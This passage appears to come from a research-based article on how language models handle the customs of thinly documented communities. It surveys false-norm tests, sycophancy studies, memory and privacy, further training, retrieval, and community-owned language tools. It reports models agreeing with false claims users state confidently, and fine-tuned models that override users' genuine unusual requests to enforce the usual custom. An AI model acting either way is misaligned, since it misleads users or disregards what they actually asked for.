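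How the prompt presented a false norm mattered even more. The researchers kept the norm's wording the same and changed only the text around it. The next table gives the percentage of answers that still fitted the real custom.

| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Plain statement after the country | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
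| "Someone told me this" | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Plain statement before the country | 38.8 | 43.5 | 80.5 |
| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Trusting a guidebook more than hearsay is reasonable, but these prompts only mentioned a guide, without naming it or giving evidence that it was reliable. Documents an assistant retrieves would seem just as authoritative. The effect of order is harder to defend, since putting a sentence first doesn't make it less likely to be true.

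The researchers tested these presentations only on false norms. If models respond to true ones the same way, users who express doubt will be at a disadvantage. Someone who writes "I think my family gives cash, but I'm not sure" may get the default advice, while a visitor who confidently repeats a travel guide's mistake gets agreement.

### Trusting users or checking them

A model has no direct way to tell a true description of a custom from a false one if the custom was missing from its training data. If it accepts whatever users write, it will help a villager who describes the local funeral correctly, but it will also repeat the errors of a tourist who misunderstood the ceremony. In CultureLens, Llama restated a false norm as fact in 75% of its answers, Gemma in 85% and Qwen in 58%. If such text ends up on the web, it could become training data, and a few wrong pages matter more for a community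 that has few pages in total.

Checking each account against the model's default advice would be worse for most users outside the English-speaking countries. The models' default advice fitted the documented norm in only 38% to 50% of the scenes from those places, so a model that accepted only accounts matching its default would reject at least half of the true ones. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) warns that people may come to trust AI output over the knowledge and experience of marginalised groups. An assistant that corrects a Lumasaba speaker about a Lumasaba funeral would encourage this.

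A middle course is to use Bayes' rule to weigh an account by how reliable its source is likely to be. In the invented funeral example, the model begins with a 20% probability that guests bring cash, and the user then writes that they do. Suppose that members of a community are 19 times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 0.25 to 4.75, a probability of 83%, and the model should advise cash. A rumour that is 1.5 times as likely if true as if false raises the probability to only 27%.

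This calculation has two weak points. The model can't easily distinguish a community member from a tourist, because both may type the same sentence. The starting 20% may also be a poor guide to this community. A model adjusted for this would defer more to users from thinly documented communities, but it would then have the least protection against false claims about those communities.

Leading models show a similar tension on general facts. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models exam questions along with claims that contradicted the models' own answers, half of which were claims that were correct. Claude Opus 5 switched to the claimed answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was therefore harder to mislead but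 also harder to correct. Telling models not to defer to users made them less likely to accept claims from trustworthy sources too. The questions had textbook answers, so the figures don't show how the same models treat claims about customs.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to correct a false norm in a prompt, but it can also make answers less accurate when the norm is true. CultureLens first trained models only to give better advice from the name of a country. That advice improved by 5 to 12 points, but the models followed false norms even more often than before. CultureLens then added examples in which the right response was to correct a false norm. After this training, 85% to 93% of answers to prompts with a false norm fitted the real custom, including in eight countries that the training had left out. However, answers to prompts with a true norm became 5 to 7 points less accurate than before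 any training.

The larger problem appeared when someone in a scene simply wanted something unusual. The researchers had a model rewrite false norms as genuine requests, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. Someone who makes such a request isn't claiming anything about local custom, and the considerate response is to do what they ask. The table shows how often the models advised this in a sample of 500 scenes.

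| Version of the model | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74.9% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| After training to correct false norms | 25.6% | 36.0% | 21.0% |

The models had learned to treat departures from the documented custom as mistakes, even when someone wanted them. This is a serious failure for an assistant meant to do what people want, and it would most affect families who have dropped or changed a custom.

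Adding examples of genuine requests solved this problem for Llama, the only model the researchers tried it on. Llama then advised complying every time, and in 99% of these answers it also mentioned that the usual custom differed. The examples also lowered its resistance to false norms, by only about three points when the country was named but from 80.4% to 66.6% when it wasn't. All the requests in this test were genuine and had a similar form, so it is unknown whether the model would accept a false claim worded as a request.

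The results for requests suggest a way to ease the dilemma. If a user says "My family gives cash at funerals" and asks what to bring, an assistant could follow that account, because the answer doesn't depend on what other families do. An article about the whole community's funerals needs better evidence because readers will rely on it, so the assistant could attribute the user's account or check it. The assistant would still have to judge borderline cases, such as a newcomer who describes what everyone in the village expects.

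Users also need to be able to tell when an assistant doubts a claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements about school and university subjects, in five languages. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their responses to requests for study material or academic papers on the false claims. They pushed back less often when the prompt attributed the claim to a textbook than when it attributed it to a friend. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the pushback was only indirect, and a study with 300 people found that ambiguous pushback may leave their mistaken beliefs in place. If a user's account is true, indirect pushback could hide the fact that the assistant has disregarded it.

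### The work of explaining

Even if an assistant accepts all the context a user provides, the user still has to write it. Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, held a two-day workshop in the United States with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino adults aged 18 to 24. The participants talked to ChatGPT about problems such as stress and pressure from parents. They found it repetitive and laborious to keep clarifying their backgrounds, and one complained of "needing to explain things again and again".

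Supplying context didn't always work either. One international student began by giving her age, gender and country of origin, but ChatGPT gave her advice meant for immigrants settling in a new country. Other participants reported that the chatbot lost details they had mentioned moments earlier.

A larger survey suggests that many people elsewhere have reason to do such work. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) asked AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about their challenges or concerns with the tools. Of the 385 whose answers could be classified, 51.9% chose at least one cultural or linguistic problem. The most common was that the tool misunderstood their accent or language (29.0%), followed by a lack of cultural awareness (21.2%). The respondents were volunteers, mostly young and highly educated, so people with less schooling or weaker English may well have more trouble.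 The survey didn't measure how much time users spent explaining context to the tools.

Users also have to know what needs explaining. The customs that seem most obvious to them may be the ones missing from a model's training data, and they may discover the gap only after getting bad advice.

### Profiles and memory

A stored profile would let people explain their background only once. One workshop participant suggested a page for this information, like the form patients fill in before a first medical appointment. Another group designed a questionnaire covering ethnicity, immigration history, household and beliefs, which the chatbot would consult in every later conversation.

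A model given a user's profile may predict what a typical member of the user's group wants instead of what that user wants. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, which included their age, education, occupation and continent. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions with each profile in the prompt, and the researchers compared their answers with the respondent's own. For GPT-5.1, adding the profile raised the average correlation with people's real answers only from 0.584 to 0.613. In 80.8% of cases, its answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the respondent's own were. For another member of the group picked at random, the figure would be about 50%.

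When a model has only a profile like this, the group's typical answer is often the best guess, so the result partly reflects the limits of what such labels can reveal. That guess is still a poor basis for treating someone who differs from the group. When the researchers replaced the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's stereotyping figure fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. But its correlation with people's real answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, slightly below the level with no information at all.

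A specific custom is probably more useful to store than a label such as an ethnicity. In CultureLens, stating only the norm worked better than stating only the country. An assistant can learn more about a funeral from "Our family writes down what each guest gives" than from the user's ethnicity, and it doesn't have to assume that the user is typical.

Assistants already collect some of this information without a form. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved in its memory from 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States. Users had explicitly asked it to remember something in only 4% of cases, and it saved the rest without such a request. About 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had written, so some of the others may have been doubtful inferences. Users can review and delete entries if they think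 to look.

Stored context can also affect answers it shouldn't. *PersistBench* (2026) describes a failure in which a remembered belief or identity sways an answer that should be neutral and factual. Earlier tests of user profiles found the same kind of harm. A profile written to improve advice about funerals could therefore make answers about physics worse, unless the assistant ignores it when it isn't relevant.

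### Privacy

Much of the context that would help with customs is sensitive. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't store details such as race, religion or health unless the user asks it to. This protects people who mention their faith in passing, but those who want their religion taken into account have to ask. Dash and colleagues estimate that 7% of the saved entries nonetheless contained data, mainly about health, in the categories that European law protects most strictly. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

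Most of the workshop participants weren't worried about such storage. They wanted the chatbot to know more about them, and when they discussed privacy they mainly meant gossip among friends. One accidentally gave away her home address while asking for cooking ideas. The risk is greater than it looks for someone from a small community, because a rare language, a town and an occupation may identify a person without a name.

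Jeon and colleagues recommend that assistants explain why they want information and help users share only what the request needs. For instance, a user could say that people around them don't discuss mental health openly, and leave out their ethnicity. But CultureLens found that models followed an unfamiliar custom much less often when the prompt didn't say where it came from, so assistants may be less likely to follow the customs users describe if those users keep their background private.

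## Can more data or retrieval close the gap?

Users may have to explain the same custom in every new conversation. Developers can try to supply this information themselves, either by training the model on more text from a community or by connecting it to documents it can look up when a request arrives. These methods have raised test scores, but mostly in languages and cultures with far more text than the smallest communities have.

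### Further training on local text

The most direct method is to continue a model's original training with text from the community. Developers usually mix in some English, because a model can lose old skills as it learns new ones.

In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) collected 915 million words of Yiddish, a language with about a million speakers, mostly from some 12,000 digitised books and two discussion forums. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on this text and a smaller amount of English, which took about 207 hours on a single processor. The model's average score on 14 Yiddish tests rose from 56.8 to 62.6.

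Most of that improvement was in language skills. The largest gains were in translation from English into Yiddish, where a quality score rose from 59.6 to 75.3 on journalism and literature by native writers. On a common-sense test with two options, the trained model scored 47.1%, no better than guessing, although the test was a machine translation.

Regional models are built with the same method, but for several languages at once. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how AI Singapore adapted two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models to Southeast Asia. The training data included text in the region's languages, sentences paired with English translations, and material on reasoning and code. The table compares each adapted model with Nvidia's version on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages. A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word.

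| Size of model | Tokens of further training | Nvidia's version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 150 billion | 46.06 | 51.57 |
| 120 billion parameters | 33.5 billion | 49.30 | 63.44 |

The larger model gained more from less text, so the amount of text can't be the main reason their gains differed. Both models also went through a second stage, which used what a stronger model would have written at each point in their answers. These scores therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the regional text.

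Extra text helps less if a model breaks the language into too many tokens. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokeniser, which produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser. A given number of training tokens therefore contains only about a fifth as much Khmer. In the Yiddish experiment, the average Yiddish word took nearly six tokens and the average English word about 1.3. *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), on the Wikimedia movement's blog Diff, points out that requests in such languages also cost users more and take longer to process. Inefficient tokenisation doesn't rule out improvement, though, since Tamil was among the languages in which the larger SEA-LION model improved most.

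Other developers try to cover much of the world with one model. Over 3,000 people from 110 countries contributed to the first Aya model, which covered 101 languages, according to *Aya Model* (2024). *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes the later Tiny Aya, which covers over 70 languages with only 3.35 billion parameters. Swiss universities trained Apertus, released in 2025, on text in more than 1,000 languages.

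A place on such a list doesn't guarantee good service. On Chen and Jumelet's grammar test, Tiny Aya's performance was heavily skewed towards the languages with the most text, and it did poorly in low- and mid-resource ones. Its regional versions also showed no clear advantage on riddles from their own regions.

### Help from other languages

Training in one language can improve a model in another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. It is attractive for small languages because it may need little or no text in those languages. For example, SEA-LION's further training included no dedicated Filipino data, so its developers attribute any improvement in Filipino to transfer and to the model's better general command of languages.

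Katz and colleagues found that training Llama on Yiddish plus text from related languages was not consistently better than training it on Yiddish plus English alone. Yiddish is a Germanic language written in Hebrew script, with many words of Hebrew and Aramaic origin. The researchers kept the Yiddish text the same and changed the rest of the mixture. One version replaced some of the English with Hebrew and German, and another added Hebrew, German, Russian and Polish. On several Yiddish tasks, both versions did worse than Llama had done before any of this training.

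Text from related languages might still help a language with much less text than Yiddish, since the model in this experiment already had 915 million Yiddish words to learn from. But even if a model learns grammar from a related language, it may not learn the right customs. Most Yiddish speakers are Jewish and most German speakers are not, so a model that uses German text to fill gaps about Yiddish-speaking families could describe the wrong funeral customs.

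### Translated training data

Developers can also translate the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. This produces thousands of examples in a new language without anyone writing them, but their content still comes from the source culture. An American example about planning Thanksgiving dinner, translated into Basque, teaches a model Basque vocabulary but nothing about Basque holidays.

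Localisation, which adapts the content of examples as well as their language, is meant to reduce this problem. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) introduces localised instructions for European languages and compares them with another training set, MITS. Four small models fine-tuned in Basque (trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) scored 0.007 to 0.014 higher with the localised set, out of a maximum of 1. The score measures an answer's similarity to a reference answer, so these small gains don't show whether the advice suited Basque users any better.

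Translation can also distort the language itself. In Katz and colleagues' translation test, words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 6.2% of the content words in the native writers' Yiddish, but only 1.6% in Llama's translations and 4.7% after the further training. Llama often replaced everyday words of this origin with Germanic ones, which left its Yiddish understandable but less natural.

Llama may have learned this pattern from machine-translated web pages. Katz and colleagues examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a large public collection of web text for training models. Only 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 10.2% of the text in the native sources and 3.6% in the machine-translated pages. The resemblance suggests a link but doesn't prove it, because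 Meta hasn't published Llama's training text.

### Damage to small Wikipedias

Poor translations are especially harmful in small Wikipedia editions, which may be the only reference work in their language and which developers routinely use as training data. The clearest case is Greenlandic, which has roughly 60,000 speakers. In September 2025, Wikimedia's language committee accepted a proposal to close the edition and gave its reasons in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language, and a single administrator had to find and delete it.

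Large Wikipedia editions can organise clean-up campaigns, but small ones have too few editors. Gujarati Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles in May 2026, with 84 active editors and three administrators, according to Diff. Article counts can make this shortage hard to see. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has over six million articles, but one automated program created almost all of them.

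DW's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026) describes the danger of a loop in which language models learn from Wikipedia and their text and translations then enter its smaller editions. Parts of this loop are well supported. Bad machine text reached the Greenlandic edition, and machine-translated pages make up much of the Yiddish in mC4. However, neither case shows that errors an earlier model put on Wikipedia made a later model worse at a language.

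An article's origin isn't a reliable sign of its quality either. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 106 Swahili Wikipedia articles and flagged 41.5% as the work of bots or a translation tool, compared with 13.3% of articles across all the languages it covered. The tool, Content Translation, gives editors a machine-translated draft to correct. The number of articles created with it on Indian-language Wikipedias grew from under 11,000 to 59,641 in three years. Diff reports that editors deleted these articles less often than those written from scratch. This is encouraging, but deletion is also less likely because a translated article starts with a topic and sources that another edition has already accepted.

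*Ten thousand translated articles* (Diff, 2026), by the founder of a project that pays translators, reports on 119 articles they produced with AI drafts. The translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication, and 5% to 6% of the errors altered the meaning. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article. An edition with a handful of volunteers can't check many articles at that rate.

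### Model-written examples and add-on modules

When local examples are scarce, developers can have a language model generate them, but the examples may reproduce the model's existing assumptions. In the invented funeral example, 90% of guests bring cash, but the model's estimate is 20%. If it generates 1,000 examples that match its estimate, 200 will mention cash. Training on them adds no information about the community and can make the error harder to correct.

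The formula from earlier for mixing a group's own data with a global rate shows by how much. The global rate of 20% counted for 100 examples, so 75 real local examples were enough to raise the estimate to 50%. After 1,000 model-written examples, the mistaken rate counts for 1,100, and the same 75 real examples raise the estimate only to

(75 × 0.90 + 1,100 × 0.20) / 1,175 ≈ 0.24.

Reaching 50% would now take 825 real examples. This calculation assumes that invented and real examples carry equal weight, but a developer could give the real ones more.

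Another way to reduce the risk is to base the examples on documents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, built a system called CultureManager that works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes search queries about a culture and a task, such as spotting offensive language in Arabic.
2. A search program finds web pages, and GPT-4o summarises them.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into training examples, about 1,000 for each culture.
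4. The examples train a small add-on module for that culture, while the main model stays unchanged.

A layer of the main model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, W. The module adds a correction to W, the product of two much smaller tables, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA instead. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the module has about 65,000 numbers to learn for that layer, compared with 16.8 million in W. Because the modules are so small, a developer can keep a separate one for each culture, and the model selects one based on the request.

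Zhang and colleagues tested the modules with Llama 3.1 8B on ten tasks, two for each of five cultures. The next table gives the average F1 scores for each culture. F1 measures how well a model identifies the right cases without flagging wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Survey fine-tuning means training on answers from the World Values Survey.

| Culture | Original model | Cultural prompt | Survey fine-tuning | Add-on module |
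|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 61.7 |

The modules did best of these four options for every culture, but a prompt telling the model to consider the culture came within about four points for all except Chinese. Several of the tasks, such as detecting spam, also have little to do with customs. On direct true-or-false questions about life in China, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Turkey, the modules raised another small model's average from about 42 to 60. This gain is better evidence of cultural learning, though some of it may come from practice with the question format.

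One reason to keep cultures in separate modules is that training on several at once may make them interfere with one another, but the evidence is mixed. When the researchers combined the survey answers from all five cultures, scores fell for four of them, but combining an expanded version of the same data raised scores for three.

All of these cultures are large and well documented. For a small community, the search in the second step might return little, and GPT-4o would then fill the gaps with its own assumptions. The model also chooses the module from a list of cultures, so someone from an unlisted community gets either no module or the one for a larger culture that the model mistakes for theirs.

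### Retrieval

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and fetches documents when a request arrives. A typical system splits its documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds those passages to the prompt. If someone corrects a document, the next answer can reflect the change without retraining.

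For retrieval to help with a custom, three things have to go right. Ignoring what the model can recall unaided,

chance of a right answer = chance that a document describes the custom × chance that the search finds it × chance that the model uses it correctly.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of a well-documented culture's customs appear in some document, a search finds 90% of those, and the assistant correctly uses 85% of what the search finds. The assistant would then get about 73% of the customs right. If only 10% of a small community's customs appear in any document and the search finds half of those, the share falls to about 4%, even if the assistant still uses 85% of what is found correctly. A perfect search would raise it only to 8.5%.

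Experiments suggest that models can often use a relevant text once they have it. In the test of facts from the Cantonese and Bavarian Wikipedias, the models got most answers right when Pei and colleagues gave them the relevant article. This avoided the other two difficulties, because the facts had already been written down and the models didn't have to find the text. Searching the web gave much less consistent results. It helped one model with practical problems but made another worse at riddles.

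A lack of documents is harder to fix than poor search. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing for Wikipedia, notes that editors in lower-resourced languages struggle partly because they lack suitable sources in those languages. A retrieval system would face the same shortage. Chakraborty and colleagues found that cultural systems with a retrieval component were most often used for translation, so less work has gone into using retrieval to give advice.

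One of the few reported attempts to use retrieval with a very small language involved Seediq, an Indigenous language of Taiwan. At a workshop described in Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026), organisers asked the chatbot Grok to consult the Seediq Wikipedia and translate a Chinese paragraph into Seediq. Community members found the result mostly understandable, but it mixed features of different dialects, which Wikipedia groups under one language label. The organisers couldn't tell whether the retrieval system had failed to separate the dialects or their prompt should have named one. This is a single demonstration, but it shows that retrieving text in the right language isn't always enough to produce a good translation.

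Retrieved text can also be wrong, and models readily follow false claims when a prompt says they come from a guide to local customs. Retrieval from a Wikipedia edition with many errors could therefore put those errors into an answer.

### Better scores and better help

The gains in Yiddish, in Southeast Asian languages and on CultureManager's tasks are all in test scores. They make it plausible that users would get better help, but don't show that any did. The Yiddish model isn't yet an assistant, since Katz and colleagues leave training it to follow instructions for future work. Its most immediate users are scholars who search old newspapers and Holocaust testimonies, and better recognition of names helps them even without an assistant.

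Tests can miss faults that matter to speakers. For Yiddish translations, the standard quality score correlated only weakly (0.23) with how well the model reproduced words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin. A translation could therefore score well and still sound foreign to its intended readers.

A machine-translated test can rank the weaker model higher. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested a model and fine-tuned versions of it on mathematics questions in Greek. On questions translated by people, the original model got 95.6% right and one fine-tuned version got 94.0%. On machine-translated questions, the original got 90.7% and the fine-tuned version got 95.1%. The training examples and the machine translations came from the same family of commercial models, so the fine-tuned version had learned that family's style of Greek. The machine-translated questions alone would have made it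 look as if fine-tuning had improved the model's mathematics.

Researchers have also put more effort into measuring cultural knowledge than into improving it. Chakraborty and colleagues counted over 100 papers with datasets on cultural knowledge, but fewer than 20 that tried to improve it. Of the papers that tried to improve a cultural ability, 82% targeted only one. They warn that improving one doesn't automatically improve another, whereas a useful assistant needs several at once. In CultureManager's results, for example, training on Chinese survey answers made the model worse at the Chinese tasks. Fine-tuning on CultureConverse conversations, the closest test of advice, produced only tiny gains, and a language model played the users.

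### How much local material each method needs

The methods differ greatly in how much they require from a community. The last table lists the local material used in each example above.

| Method | Example | Local material |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yiddish | 915 million words |
| Add-on module | CultureManager | About 1,000 model-written examples per culture, based on web pages |
| Survey fine-tuning | World Values Survey | Answers to about 50 questions per culture |
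| Retrieval | Cantonese and Bavarian facts | One article containing the answer |
| Cross-lingual transfer | Filipino in SEA-LION | No dedicated text in the further training |
| Translated examples | Thanksgiving dinner in Basque | None, but a translation system that works in the language |

Few small languages could match the 915 million words in the Yiddish collection. In a set of slides, Kevin Scannell estimates that everything ever written in Irish very likely totals less than a billion words, and Irish has far more writing than most minority languages. In a community of 10,000 speakers, each person would have to write about 91,500 words, roughly the length of a novel, to match the Yiddish collection. A million sentences would still require 100 from each speaker, including children, and at 15 words per sentence would total less than 2% of the Yiddish text.

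Many speakers would struggle to type that much in their own language. According to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, over 6,000 of the world's more than 7,000 living languages lack support across mainstream devices, operating systems and applications.

A community of 10,000 people could produce a thousand examples if one in ten wrote one, and a few people could write a short guide to local funerals for a retrieval system. These methods need little local material and can supply missing facts, so they would suit a low-resource culture whose members use a language models handle well, such as Cherokee users who write in English. They would do much less for people who can write to an assistant only in a low-resource language. The guide could be in English, but the model would still have to understand questions and write answers in their language,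 and so little material can't teach it a language that is rare in its training data.

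## What can communities build and control themselves?

A developer that adds local text to a model chooses the languages, collects the material and decides when the result is good enough to release. Some communities now make these decisions themselves. They mostly build tools for one task, such as translation or transcription, because training a general assistant from scratch is far beyond their budgets. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, which reports on experiments at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, notes that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 processors that can cost $25,000 to $30,000 each. At those prices, the processors alone would cost at least $400 million.

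Small tools have become much cheaper to build, partly because AI can help write the code. An article in The Conversation in September 2026 describes three such tools, for speakers of Hula, Tetun and Dinka. Bri Olewale, who leads the Hula project, contributed to the article, so its optimistic view is partly an insider's.

### Tools for Hula, Tetun and Dinka

The Vavanagi project collects English sentences with translations into Hula, a language with about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. According to *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026), the project began in a WhatsApp group whose members wondered whether AI could speed up Bible translation. One member, who had a technical background but wasn't a web developer, built the project's website with AI coding assistants. Technology costs came to less than $20.

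An administrator loads English sentences, and members translate them in writing, sometimes adding a voice recording. Four reviewers, who also run the WhatsApp group, approve each translation or send it back with comments. The 77 translators have produced 12,124 sentence pairs, and 91% of the sentences needed only one attempt. Members who live in towns, and may use little Hula themselves, contribute to a fund that pays translators in the village 0.10 kina per sentence.

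The collection is still tiny for model training. The median sentence has eight words, so the total is roughly 100,000 words. The translators' fastest batch was 1,500 sentences in three days. Even at that pace, a million sentences would take about five and a half years. The group plans to train a translation model and then a speech recogniser, but it is still collecting data. Because the sentences are translated from English, they show more about Hula vocabulary than about Hula customs. The group may later use the site to record oral histories, place names and songs.

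Tulun is already in use at Maluk Timor, a health organisation in Timor-Leste that translates training material into Tetun, the country's lingua franca. Nurses and community health workers there are more comfortable learning in Tetun than in English or Portuguese. Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025), in *TULUN*, explain how it works:

1. A translation program produces a first draft.
2. Tulun looks up words from the English text in the organisation's glossary, and finds similar sentences among its past translations.
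3. A language model revises the draft with the help of these matches.
4. The user sees the changes and the matches behind them, and can correct the glossary.

The Tetun glossary has 2,698 entries. In one example, the first draft uses *kanek* (wound) for a burn, and the language model replaces it with the glossary's term, *keimadura*. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely several methods matched human translations in Tetun health material and in transcripts in Bislama, the national language of Vanuatu.

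| Method | Tetun | Bislama |
|---|---|---|
| MADLAD-400, a translation program | 35.8 | 15.2 |
| OPUS-MT, a translation program | 16.0 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with ten examples | 44.6 | 45.4 |
| Tulun, with a draft from MADLAD-400 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Tulun, with a draft from OPUS-MT | 34.3 | 48.1 |

Tulun's best scores are far above those of the translation programs, but only about three points above Gemini's. A bad first draft can cancel the benefit. With drafts from OPUS-MT, which is very weak in Tetun, Tulun scored ten points lower than Gemini alone. A glossary can also do harm. In a separate test in Rundi, an African language, a glossary from another project led the model to make wrong changes, and the result scored 1.3 points lower than the first draft.

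Both people who rated Tulun gave it full marks for overall usefulness, but they were co-authors of the paper. Neither their ratings nor the translation scores show whether health workers learned more from the translated material.

There is much less evidence about the Dinka–English dictionary app. Alier Makoi Achuoth, from South Sudan, used AI models to design and build it and to collect and organise its data. Dinka's roughly five million speakers can use the app to translate words and check their meanings. The Conversation doesn't report the number of entries or users, or any accuracy test.

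### Māori speech and African translation

Te Hiku Media, a radio station that represents five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has a longer record. It has been archiving its broadcasts since 1990, and built a speech recogniser to make them easier to use. The first version learned from nearly 400 hours of speech that the station collected in a public campaign. The usual measure of such a system is

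word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript.

This rate has fallen from 27% to 10%, according to *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a 2024 conference paper by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues. More recent figures are vaguer. The station's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, claims 92% accuracy in Scoop's *Media Collaboration To Develop Māori Language Tools*, and the notes to Something for the People's 2025 podcast interview, *Peter-Lucas Jones*, give "over 90%".

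Te Hiku measures its speech recogniser's progress on its own test, which has 37 speakers. FLEURS, a widely used multilingual test, has only four for Māori. Duncan and colleagues found that the Māori part of FLEURS contained beginners' grammar mistakes, poor pronunciation and hardly any mention of Māori people. Te Hiku's test gives priority to four native speakers born before 1930, whose speech the station wants learners to imitate. As the recogniser improved on these speakers, it got worse on FLEURS, so a developer using only FLEURS would have thought it was deteriorating.

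*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Te Hiku's speech recognition model that the team held back even though its error rate had improved. Native speakers in the north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but this one turned *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless *haka mua*. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English training data had caused the problem, and fixed it by adding about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and over 500 hours of synthetic data that mixed the two languages. This is good evidence that community control can change the product as well as its ownership, because a team that relied on the average error rate would have released the faulty version.

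Masakhane, a network led mainly by African researchers and programmers, covers many more languages. Olewale and colleagues credit it with translation datasets and tests for more than 30 African languages. Science's *AI often mangles African languages* (2024) reports that many newer projects grew out of it. The datasets are for building and testing translation systems, so they don't show how well an assistant serves speakers of these languages.

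### The case for control

Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, argues in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that organisations promoting new language datasets often want access to new markets, and that they sideline groups that have long done this work.

The CARE principles for Indigenous data are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a community should benefit from the use of its data and decide what others may do with it. Those who use the data are responsible for how they treat the people it describes.

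Māori technologist Amber Craig makes a similar economic argument in Te Ao Māori News' *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (2026). Craig expects companies to take Māori data, profit from it, and then sell Māori people information about their own knowledge and ancestry.

Lack of consent is a separate objection. About 25,000 people use New Zealand Sign Language, and videos of them signing are easy to find. In Te Ao Māori News' *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (2026), the language's official board says that being publicly visible doesn't mean people have agreed to let anyone train AI on their signing.

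Licences can turn these objections into conditions of use. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* gives people access to the station's speech tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. The licence for Kaituhi, Te Hiku Media's transcription service, forbids using the service to build Māori datasets or language models. People can still use it for other purposes, and the University of Otago offers it free to research staff and students.

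Communities also have knowledge that they don't want in any AI system. In November 2026, Karaitiana Taiuru presented a specification with 80 mandatory requirements for developers who handle Māori data. According to Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026), the specification lets developers use *noa* data freely but requires them to consult the guardians of *tapu* data before using it. *Rāhui* data is too sacred for an AI system and must stay offline. The specification is still at an early stage, so there is little evidence of how well it works.

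Communities that own their data may still depend on outside companies to store or process it. Vavanagi keeps its translations in Firebase, Google's cloud database, and the tested version of Tulun relied on Google's Gemini. A Māori storage network offers stronger protection. It encrypts the data, and only the group that deposited it has the keys, according to RNZ's *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026).

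### The case for open data

The main argument for open data is that general assistants can learn about a community only from material they can access. Many people will ask the assistant already on their phone, even if specialised tools exist. In *African cultures and languages deserve to be digitised*, Chukura (2026) describes asking Claude for the history of the Shilluk of South Sudan and getting only a few short paragraphs. Much of that history is oral, and it disappears as elders die.

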